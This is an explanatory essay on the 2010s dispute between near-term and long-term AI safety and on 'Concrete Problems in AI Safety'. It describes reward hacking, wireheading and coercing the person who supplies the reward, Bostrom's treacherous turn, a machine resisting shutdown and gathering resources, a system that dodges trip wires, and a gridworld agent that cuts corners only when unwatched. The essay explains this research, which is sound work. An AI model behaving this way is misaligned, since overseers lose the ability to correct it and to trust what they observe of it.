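# Near-term and long-term AI safety, and the idea that small and large accidents share causes

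## The dispute before 2016 and the terms it used

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. In the mid-2010s, some researchers worked on systems that people already used, such as self-driving cars and software that predicts which patients will fall ill. Others worked on a danger that was still entirely in the future, that machines would surpass humans at most intellectual tasks and people would no longer be able to correct them. These concerns are usually called "near-term" and "long-term", and the groups that held them were separate and often unfriendly. In June 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed that many failures of both kinds are accidents with common technical causes. If so, engineers can learn about a catastrophe from mistakes small enough to study safely, but if not, success at preventing small mistakes is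 poor evidence about large ones.

### Objectives, proxies and data

Both groups relied on a few ideas from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns its behavior from examples or trial and error rather than from rules a programmer writes.

An objective function is the formal measure that a system is designed to maximize. A navigation app might score each route by the minutes it saves and suggest the one with the highest score. Anything the score leaves out doesn't affect the choice. The app will pick the quickest route even if it runs past a school at closing time, unless the formula accounts for schools.

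People's real aims are often hard to express as a number, so designers measure something closely related, called a proxy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. The amount of dirt collected is a sensible proxy for a clean floor, but if the robot can also empty its own container, it scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and vacuuming it up again. The robot has not malfunctioned, and it fully satisfies its formal requirement, but the requirement is wrong because it should have concerned the state of the floor.

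Engineers who verify a system prove that if its surroundings meet some assumptions φ, its behavior will meet some requirements ψ. Even if the proof is sound, the system can do harm, either because φ is false where the system runs or because ψ misstates what people want. The vacuum cleaner is an example of the second fault. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can rule out that fault, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check ψ against.

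Reinforcement learning is training in which actions that earn reward become more likely, much as a dog repeats what earns it a biscuit. The method can also encourage behavior the trainer didn't intend. A dog that gets a biscuit each time it comes in from the garden may start going out more. For a machine, the reward is a number that serves as the objective function. Russell and colleagues expected very capable learners to run into something like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimize it hard. At the extreme, the learner would manipulate the reward signal itself.

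Training data are the examples from which a system learns. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, explained in a 2016 New York Times op-ed that a face-recognition program trained mostly on photographs of white people will have more trouble recognizing everybody else. The problem here is in φ, because the designers have in effect assumed that the users will resemble the people in the photographs.

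### Superintelligence and its critics

The long-term group took its argument largely from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a machine whose final goal is to please its sponsor. The best plan for achieving that goal might be to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. The sponsor would never have agreed to this, but nothing in the goal as written counts against it. A machine too weak to get away with the plan might hide it until it was strong enough, then act on it. Bostrom called this change in behavior a treacherous turn.

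Apart from the concealment, this case resembles the vacuum cleaner's, but the owner may not be able to fix it the same way. The vacuum cleaner's owner switches it off and rewrites the requirement. Two points by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which appear in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), give reason to doubt that this would work on a much more capable machine. The machine's goals may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help it finish almost any task. Being switched off would prevent it from finishing. The argument doesn't depend on the machine hating humanity or having a body. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom explained that a superintelligence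 with no direct means of affecting the physical world might manipulate people into acting for it.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced the choice to put long-term AI risk ahead of present harms to an ethical premise. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them, so even a small probability of a permanent catastrophe outweighs most present troubles. Baum found it ironic that equality is also the reason to object to racial bias in criminal sentencing, yet by the same reasoning, that bias is minor unless it changes the long-term future.

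The critics could not accept that ranking. In the New York Times op-ed *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Google's photo app had labeled pictures of black people as gorillas, and Nikon's camera software had read Asian faces as blinking. The most serious case was software that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk at about twice the rate of white defendants. The software's maker kept the formula secret, so nobody outside the company could say why.

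Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, extended the complaint from particular errors to the lack of any agreed way to measure how such systems affect people over time. In one of their cases, researchers had built a model to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts such patients at high risk. The hospital had a rule of sending them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the model's training data as patients who had needed further care. A programmer looking only at the code and the data would have struggled to notice this problem. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the hospital's guidelines as well, and to draw on fields such as law, sociology and anthropology.

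Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, raised a different objection in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could do anything productive about yet. He thought that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms" and that the larger worry was machines displacing workers faster than industrialization had. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he went further, arguing that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

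Crawford and Ng are often grouped together, and they did agree on priorities, but their arguments were different. Calling long-term safety a "distraction" meant that it drew attention and money away from other problems, which could be true even if the long-term danger were real. Calling it "premature" meant that researchers had nothing to work on yet.

People also used the labels inconsistently. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) catalogued their uses. "Near-term" usually covered problems that society already faced or soon would, such as data privacy, algorithmic bias, crashes of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. "Long-term" sometimes meant far off in time, related to much more advanced machines, or lasting in its consequences. One writer defined "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the power of the technology. The paper then distinguished these meanings,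 as one of the later attempts to join the two groups.

### What each side thought the other had wrong

The loose labels caused some problems in a public exchange in 2016. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

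In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied that the survey did not address the argument for concern. Bostrom had written that the argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger, whereas Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, one should also ignore climate change. They described the risk as coming from deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimizer more intelligent than the people who specified its objective, rather than from a machine spontaneously turning malevolent.

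The long-term side had been saying much of this for some time. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group devoted to the long-term problem, stated that many people there, as well as Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the narrow point that a forecast of when a machine will arrive cannot refute an argument about what would happen if it did. Their reply was weaker against Ng, who complained that work done so far ahead of the machine would be useless. Someone can accept that a danger is real and decades away and still have no idea what experiment to run now. Prunkl and Whittlestone similarly concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk now, and that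 the quarrel over dates had hidden this. Etzioni's answer to the reply was conciliatory but left the substantive disagreement unchanged. He apologized for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and conceded that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### The open letter of 2015

All this came after an attempt to settle the dispute. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, hosted about 70 researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a meeting without reporters. The institute's open letter that followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed it, as did Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

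The companion document by Russell and colleagues set out the technical program and came close to the idea that small and large accidents share causes. Its short-term list covered unemployment, legal liability, weapons and privacy, followed by four headings for robust software: verification, validity, security and control. The long-term list used the same four headings, and its entry on validity noted that failures would do more harm as systems grew more powerful and autonomous. The document needed to assume only a non-negligible chance of very capable AI. It argued that this chance justified a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fire without expecting one.

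Still, the document gave no method for studying a problem on the second list through experiments on one from the first, and it did not rank either list above the other. People could therefore sign the letter without taking a side in the dispute. The two founders of the startup Vicarious signed it, and in the same month Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that their company was doing nothing about superintelligence.

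The letter's reception made the dispute worse. The computer scientist Michael Littman (2015) complained of "harrowing headlines" about a letter that contained almost nothing alarming. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had worked on the letter, told Popular Science in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that its purpose was to calm such talk and raise near-term concerns, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He worried instead that systems with high-level goals might achieve them in ways their makers had not anticipated. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's problem, though Selman offered it as an alternative. Musk then announced $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, to be distributed as grants by the institute. The magazine added a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in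 superintelligence. By June 2016 Crawford was citing the millions of dollars and the many conferences as part of the grievance.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The dispute was mostly about which AI systems to worry about, and when. Another question is how AI causes harm, and by the late 2010s the common answer was that people either misuse it or have accidents with it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described that division and argued that it was incomplete.

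Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice, such as by faking a video to deceive voters. An accident is when a system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain. Their third category, structural risk, covers harms that arise from competition and incentives even when every system works and nobody intends harm. Some historians think that Europe's railways, though they worked as designed, helped bring on the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. Similarly, better surveillance of missiles and submarines using AI might give a nuclear power reason to fear for its deterrent, and therefore to strike early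 in a crisis.

A rough way to tell misuse, accident and structural risks apart is to imagine that one person had acted differently. Restraining a malicious user reduces the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer reduces the risk of accidents. Structural risk stays about the same, just as removing one skier does little about a slope ready to avalanche.

Real cases can be hard to classify. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt pressure at the time to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. The crash was an accident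 by the definition above, and a better vision system would not have prevented it.

Some people in the field dislike the word "accident" for this reason. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the author to mean that a catastrophe might well come from negligence, and that the word seems to excuse negligence even though it is unintended. Rohin Shah replied that the word doesn't excuse anyone, at least for products, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" was the one that excuses everyone.

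These categories cut across the near-term and long-term labels. Google's mislabeled photographs and the pneumonia model's advice were accidents, and the disaster Bostrom described would be one too, because no person in it wants the result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count labor displacement, which worried Ng, and the erosion of privacy as structural harms, because both can follow from software that works exactly as its makers intended. The courtroom software is hard to classify while its formula stays secret. Even a good theory of accidents could therefore cover only part of what worried Crawford and Ng.

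## June 2016: five accident problems for present and future systems

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make accidents a subject for ordinary experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways a machine learning system can cause harm its designers never intended, and illustrates each with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The researchers expected these problems to matter more as systems grew more capable, and thought work on them could start immediately.

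Dario Amodei, who had worked on the paper at the research group Google Brain and had since moved to OpenAI, explained the motive in an interview that August, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He had found a fair amount of research on how learning systems fail, but it was scattered across unrelated papers on particular applications. He had also read Bostrom, whose warnings he found thought-provoking but too remote from existing machines to test. He wanted something between the two that drew general lessons about failure from systems engineers were already building or would build within a few years.

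### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful results that the designer didn't expect. The definition covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to a collapsed power grid, but excludes deliberate misuse. They listed privacy, fairness, security and economic effects separately as related topics, which they called urgent but did not pursue. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized how narrow the idea of an accident became when these topics were set aside.

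They sorted accidents by the point at which the design went wrong.

| Where the design went wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something its camera can't see through |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers |
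| The objective is right but the system has learned too little | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the system has learned too little | Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals on an office carpet |

An accident comes from a wrong objective if the system would still do harm with perfect learning and unlimited data, and otherwise from what the system has learned. This difference matters for predicting how stronger systems will fail. Some accidents of learning should become rarer with progress, because a robot that understands more about electricity will keep its mop away from the outlet. But better understanding won't stop the robot from breaking the vase if its objective gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

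### Side effects

Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. Nothing in the reward depends on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who foresees this can subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could ruin. The designer really wants the robot to move the box subject to common sense, which is much harder to write down.

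Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general solution to unwanted side effects because these resemble one another more than tasks do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

The most direct remedy is a penalty for changing the environment. The robot could maximize its task reward minus some multiple of d(sᵢ, s₀), where d measures the distance between the room's present state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. But because d grows no matter who causes the change, the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. However, "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through lifting a heavy box, since letting go would make it fall. Any such penalty also depends on how engineers choose to describe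 the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description records where the blades are, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

Engineers might train the penalty on many tasks and then transfer it to a new one, instead of defining it by hand. They might also limit what a robot is able to do. Most people would want a robot carrying a bucket of water to stay out of a room full of electronics, even if it hasn't broken anything. One measure of this ability, from information theory, is empowerment. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely its choices determine what happens next. Subtracting empowerment from the reward would discourage the robot from gaining influence.

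But the measure tracks precision of control rather than harm. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because it is either pressed or not. A robot gets the maximum score if somebody writes down its every movement, even though the notes hurt no one. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that people welcome some side effects, and that the real aim is to avoid harming anyone's interests. In one line of research, a person and a machine work together toward the person's goal, which the machine has to infer. According to the paper, practical systems with a rich enough model of human interests were still a long way off.

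### Reward hacking and its six sources

Reward hacking is scoring well on the formal measure in a way that defeats its purpose, as the vacuum cleaner did when it dumped its dirt and collected it again. Training reinforces both the trick and the intended behavior, because both raise the reward. Amodei and colleagues cited an older case in which a program that imitates natural selection was supposed to design a circuit that kept time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

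"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced reward hacking to six sources. One is that a robot can observe its goal only in part. A designer who wants a clean office can reward only what the sensors register, so a robot that earns points for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. In principle, the true reward can always be expressed in terms of what the robot sees and does, but the resulting formula depends on such long and complicated histories that designers can rarely use it.

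The chance of an exploitable flaw also grows with the size of the program and the number of strategies available. Super Mario World, for example, contains flaws that let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. Abstract rewards can also be exploited. To reward "tidiness", a designer may have to train a neural network to recognize it. Such networks badly misjudge certain unusual inputs, and a system seeking high scores may find those inputs.

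Sometimes a feedback loop distorts the measure. A program that shows popular advertisements in larger type will make them more popular still, until an ad that had a brief burst of clicks dominates permanently. Clicks then no longer indicate which ads people find useful.

The source of reward hacking closest to Bostrom's fears is that rewards are computed inside the machine's environment. Even the score of a board game exists in some sensor or set of transistors, and a machine that can act on that hardware can give itself any score. Researchers call this wireheading. If a person supplies the reward, the machine has an incentive to coerce that person. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes this case as especially worrying and likely to be particularly hard to prevent.

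The remaining source is Goodhart's law. In an ordinary office, the amount of cleaning a robot does may be roughly proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it might use far too much or pour the bleach down the drain.

An invented example shows how a reasonable measure can fail. The robot's reward is b, the number of liters of bleach it uses, and the cleanliness of the office is 10b − b², where 10b is the dirt the bleach removes and b² is the residue and damage it leaves behind. At 1, 2 and 3 liters, cleanliness is 9, 16 and 21. A designer who has only watched cleaners use up to 3 liters will see bleach and cleanliness rise together, and may well decide to use bleach as a measure of cleanliness. But cleanliness peaks at 25 when the robot uses 5 liters. Every liter after that still adds a point of reward while making the office worse,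 and at 10 liters cleanliness is 0.

A robot with a 3-liter tank therefore does good work under this rule. With a 10-liter tank, it earns more than three times the reward but leaves the office no better than if it had never come. The designer made the same mistake both times, and only the robot's capacity changed. There is an early hint of the problem, since the second liter adds 7 points and the third adds 5. But designers of real systems don't have the formula, and they can't count on seeing the decline in small trials.

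Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees. As they optimized each proxy harder, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that the fall is common but not inevitable. The worlds were artificial, so this figure doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in real products. They also treated each reward as a direction and measured the disagreement between two rewards as the angle between them. When the angle is less than 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy almost always helps the true goal at first, which is why a poor proxy can pass early tests.

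### Defenses against reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten defenses, most of which address only some sources of hacking. The simplest is a cap on the reward. In the bleach example, a cap of 5 points removes any reason to use more than 5 liters, provided the designer knows where the peak is. But a cap won't keep a robot from switching off its camera to avoid seeing dirt. Combining several proxies makes cheating harder. For instance, the robot could receive the lower of its scores for visible dirt and user satisfaction, though it might still do well on both by hiding rubbish in a closet.

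Other defenses protect the reward itself. Designers can train a reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the robot cannot influence it, but then they can't correct it through further learning. They can test the software, prove parts of it correct and isolate the robot from its reward signal, though they will miss some bugs, as with any software. If the robot plans by predicting the future, they can score the plan instead of the outcome. A plan to overwrite the reward function then scores badly, because the original function is still in place when the plan is scored. Similarly, a person can decide in advance not to take an addictive drug, even if they would enjoy it.

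A more ambitious idea is to make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the robot scores highly but a person would score low. The paper adds that this checking agent would have to be more powerful than the robot, in "a somewhat subtle sense".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed trip wires. Engineers leave a plausible flaw in the system on purpose, monitor it, and stop the system if it exploits the flaw. This warns of reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. A sufficiently capable system might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while doing something harmful that is harder to spot. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it means that a test can work on weak systems but fail on strong ones because of their greater capability.

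### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar conditions

The other three problems can arise even when the designer knows what the objective should be. An office robot's true objective might be how happy users would be if they spent a few hours inspecting its work. Users won't do that every evening, so training has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether users look pleased or any dirt is visible. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a statement that accompanied the paper, called the gap between these approximations and what people care about "an important source of accident risk". The gap makes side effects and reward hacking worse, because a full inspection would often catch them.

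The main remedy that Amodei and colleagues proposed was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but engineers judge it on all of them. The system has to learn which easily observed signs predict the real reward, and when they stop predicting it. As a first experiment, they suggested a simple balancing task with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts. In a better version, the system would choose which attempts reveal the reward.

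Choosing well is not easy. Amodei's example in Conn was a concert ticket lying on a desk, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow. Another proposal was a hierarchy in which a top-level agent receives rare rewards and delegates the work to sub-agents, which it rewards more often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted in passing that the sub-agents might reproduce the original problem by pursuing their own rewards at the expense of the top-level agent's goal.

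Safe exploration concerns the harm a system can do while it learns. The system has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and common methods either choose some actions at random or treat untried ones as promising. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that experiments with its propellers may crash and have no further chance to learn.

Engineers usually deal with this by adding a rule, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. Many remedies that apply more generally already existed, since this was arguably the most studied of the five problems. Engineers can let the system learn in a simulator, though no simulator captures everything. They can have it imitate experts,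 or let it experiment freely only where it can recover from mistakes, such as high above the ground for a small drone. A person can approve risky actions, but there may be too many to review or too little time, and the system must first recognize which actions are risky.

The last problem, distributional shift, arises when people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which it learned. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may ruin an office with harsh chemicals or try to wash a pet with soap. Poor performance in a new place is to be expected, but the greater danger is that such systems often remain confident, so nobody thinks to check. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for systems that usually do well in new conditions and, when they do not, can detect this and act cautiously or ask for help.

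One standard remedy is to reweight the training data so that each example x counts in proportion to p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the distribution of examples in training and p* is the distribution in use. If 10% of the recordings used to train a speech system have accented speakers, but 40% of its users have accents, each accented recording gets a weight of four. When the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get very large weights and the estimates become useless.

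The method also assumes that the right answer y depends on x in the same way under the old and new conditions, or p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Engineers can't check this without labeled data from the new conditions, which they seldom have. Following the recommendations of the pneumonia model described by Crawford and Calo would have ended the intensive care that had kept the asthma patients in its records safe. That would have broken the assumption, and reweighting the old records could not have revealed the problem.

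Some methods try only to estimate how often a system is wrong, which may be possible even where accurate predictions are not. Training on many different kinds of data can also help. Once a system has detected unfamiliar conditions, somebody still has to decide what it should do. It could ask a person, but it may not be clear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer.

### From small accidents to large ones

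Amodei and colleagues noted that reward hacking had turned up in many unrelated fields, including circuit design, advertising and games, where an agent in a boat race soon became the best-known case. This suggested to them that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that sensors capture only in part, and that competent designers would keep running into them. They also considered the opposing view, that each bad objective is just one engineer's mistake. Their evidence was a collection of cases rather than a measurement, and they concluded only that if general causes exist, research that reduces them may be a valuable contribution to safety.

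That argument shows how a lesson from one task applies to another, but not yet how a lesson from small accidents applies to large ones. For this step, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites trends in the field. Reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, and it involves a system much more closely with its surroundings than labeling photographs does. Systems and their surroundings were also becoming more complex. Complex surroundings contain more things to damage, and a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which would explain why few people had studied the problem.

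The third trend was toward greater autonomy, which removes the person who might catch a mistake. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contrasted machines that control an industrial process with software that only makes recommendations, and said that such software could usually do only limited harm. That claim is doubtful, because the courtroom software that ProPublica investigated only advised judges but could still do serious harm if they relied on it.

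"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concluded that case-by-case rules had worked for many existing systems but would not be enough for fully autonomous ones, and that the field needed "a unified approach". Researchers could develop this approach on present systems because small failures are easy to produce and study. Amodei stressed the cycle of testing for a suspected problem, finding that a system has one part of it but not another, and trying again (Conn).

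This was a good answer to Ng, who had complained that there was nothing productive to do yet. It answered Crawford less well because the paper had set aside unfairness, among other topics, although Amodei did treat the mislabeled Google photographs as a case of distributional shift.

Small accidents are convenient to study because people can recover from them, but this is also a weak point in the argument, since a large accident may not allow recovery. When an advertising program develops a bad feedback loop, the company loses some revenue and replaces the program. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave this as a reason why reward hacking had done little damage so far. But engineers can repair a system by trial and error only if they survive the errors, so they may learn little from advertising programs about a machine whose first serious failure can't be undone.

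*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called small accidents "a very concrete threat" but said that the risk of larger ones was "more difficult to gauge", and that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. It described many of its remedies as preliminary and did not claim that solving the five problems would be enough to make a very powerful system safe. Olah (2016), announcing the problems in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

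Amodei went further in interviews. In Conn, he told the interviewer, Seth Baum, that Bostrom's scenarios result when the same problems occur in a system more powerful than humans. The following year, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he could see no reason in principle why such a system couldn't destroy humanity. He thought this outcome was unlikely but worth guarding against, and disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it was the default. He suggested there might be a better than even chance that the way to make such systems safe would become clear as they drew nearer.

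This caution helped the paper's reception. Etzioni, who argued later that year that few experts saw a threat in superintelligence, said these were "the right people asking the right questions". On the long-term side, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to anyone who wondered whether the risks from advanced AI were tractable. Karnofsky wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were its friends and technical advisors.

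Amodei and Olah, two of the co-authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later helped found the AI company Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders, one of them called the paper "almost a kind of political project" and recalled talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thought that its list of problems had not held up well, and that the paper mattered more for getting credible people to agree that the subject was real. Two other co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, helped draw up a different list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which grouped the field's work under withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing hazards in deployment.

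### Four meanings of "the same mechanism"

The claim that small and large accidents share causes can hold even if the list of problems changes, but it needs to be more precise. People who say that two failures have the same mechanism may mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence. The 2016 paper did not distinguish these meanings.

The claim that small and large accidents share causes may mean only that both fit one description. Amodei made this version of the claim in Wiblin: "The same kind of thing could go wrong with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as with a simple game-playing agent or a household robot. If the objective is wrong, each can do something unpredictable and therefore dangerous. The paper also argued for this version, and because it defined accidents to include those of any size, the claim was nearly true by definition. However, two failures can fit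 one description without sharing a cause or a remedy. A grease fire and a forest fire are both combustion, but they usually start in different ways, and a pan lid will put out only the grease fire.

A stronger claim is that one feature of training causes both failures. The robot that switches off its camera and Bostrom's machine that turns its sponsor into a grinning idiot might both result from rewarding a sign of success instead of success itself. Researchers could test this by changing how they give the reward and seeing whether both kinds of failure become rarer. Amodei and colleagues also argued for the stronger claim, most directly in the passage on general causes. Their cases were all small, though, and they extended the claim to powerful systems by pointing to trends.

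A separate claim is that learning the small failure makes the large one more likely in the same system, as shoplifting might lead a teenager to burglary. This claim is not in the paper. The closest remark in it is that a system which has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". That remark is about one trick persisting rather than leading to others. To test the claim, researchers would have to train one copy of a system to cheat in minor ways, leave another copy alone, and compare how both behave when they have a chance to do something much worse.

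The idea that small and large accidents share causes would be most useful to engineers if one remedy worked for both. That hope was much of the reason for the research program in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the paper claimed only that studying practical problems in present systems was likely to be "robustly useful" against many different risks, near and distant. Such study could be useful even if no particular technique carried over to future systems.

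In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), which summarizes a talk with him that July, Amodei gave one such reason. Researchers had long put most of their effort into prediction and action and very little into specifying complex goals. If that skill was still new when AGI arrived, people might not have enough experience to get the goals right. He also thought that safety work had some benefit in the short run but more in the long run, so companies would tend to do too little of it.

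The paper's remedies suggest that accidents with the same cause may need different remedies. An office robot and a far more capable system might both cheat because their rewards measure the wrong thing. A trip wire could catch the robot every time, but the more capable system might recognize it and avoid it.

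## 2016 to 2022: accident problems in games and test environments

In December 2016, six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, Amodei and Jack Clark published a case of reward hacking from their own laboratory, OpenAI. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, a program that acts and learns from the results, that used reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, though most people assume the aim is to finish quickly and beat the other boats. The researchers had expected the score to reflect racing performance well enough to use the game as a benchmark.

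In a boat-racing game, an agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Once someone has seen what happens in the lagoon, they can fix the game by awarding points for finishing. Clark and Amodei wanted remedies that would work before anyone had spotted the flaw. They suggested that the agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or that people could rate some of its attempts. The agent could also infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. But they warned that racing games often impose only a small penalty for driving off the road,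 and an agent might apply that lesson where leaving the road is much more serious.

### Visible rewards and hidden scores

Researchers found the boat's failure by chance. To study such failures on purpose, they needed a measure of what the designer wanted that was separate from the reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) provided one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they built nine worlds on boards of at most 10 by 10 squares. An agent moves one square at a time. In most of the worlds, it loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

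Each world has a visible reward R, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures what the designer wants. If R and R* are the same, the world poses a robustness problem, in which the objective is right but something else, such as a change in the surroundings after training, makes it hard to achieve. If they differ, the world poses a specification problem, because the agent can score well on R and badly on R*.

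In one world, called the absent supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the square always deducts 30 points from the hidden score, but it deducts 30 points from the visible reward only if the supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a later paper that reuses the world, gives the totals. The nine-step detour earns 41 points on both measures. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns 47 visible points but only 17 hidden ones. The following scores are averages over supervised and unsupervised rounds.

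| What the agent does | Average visible reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unwatched | 44 | 29 |

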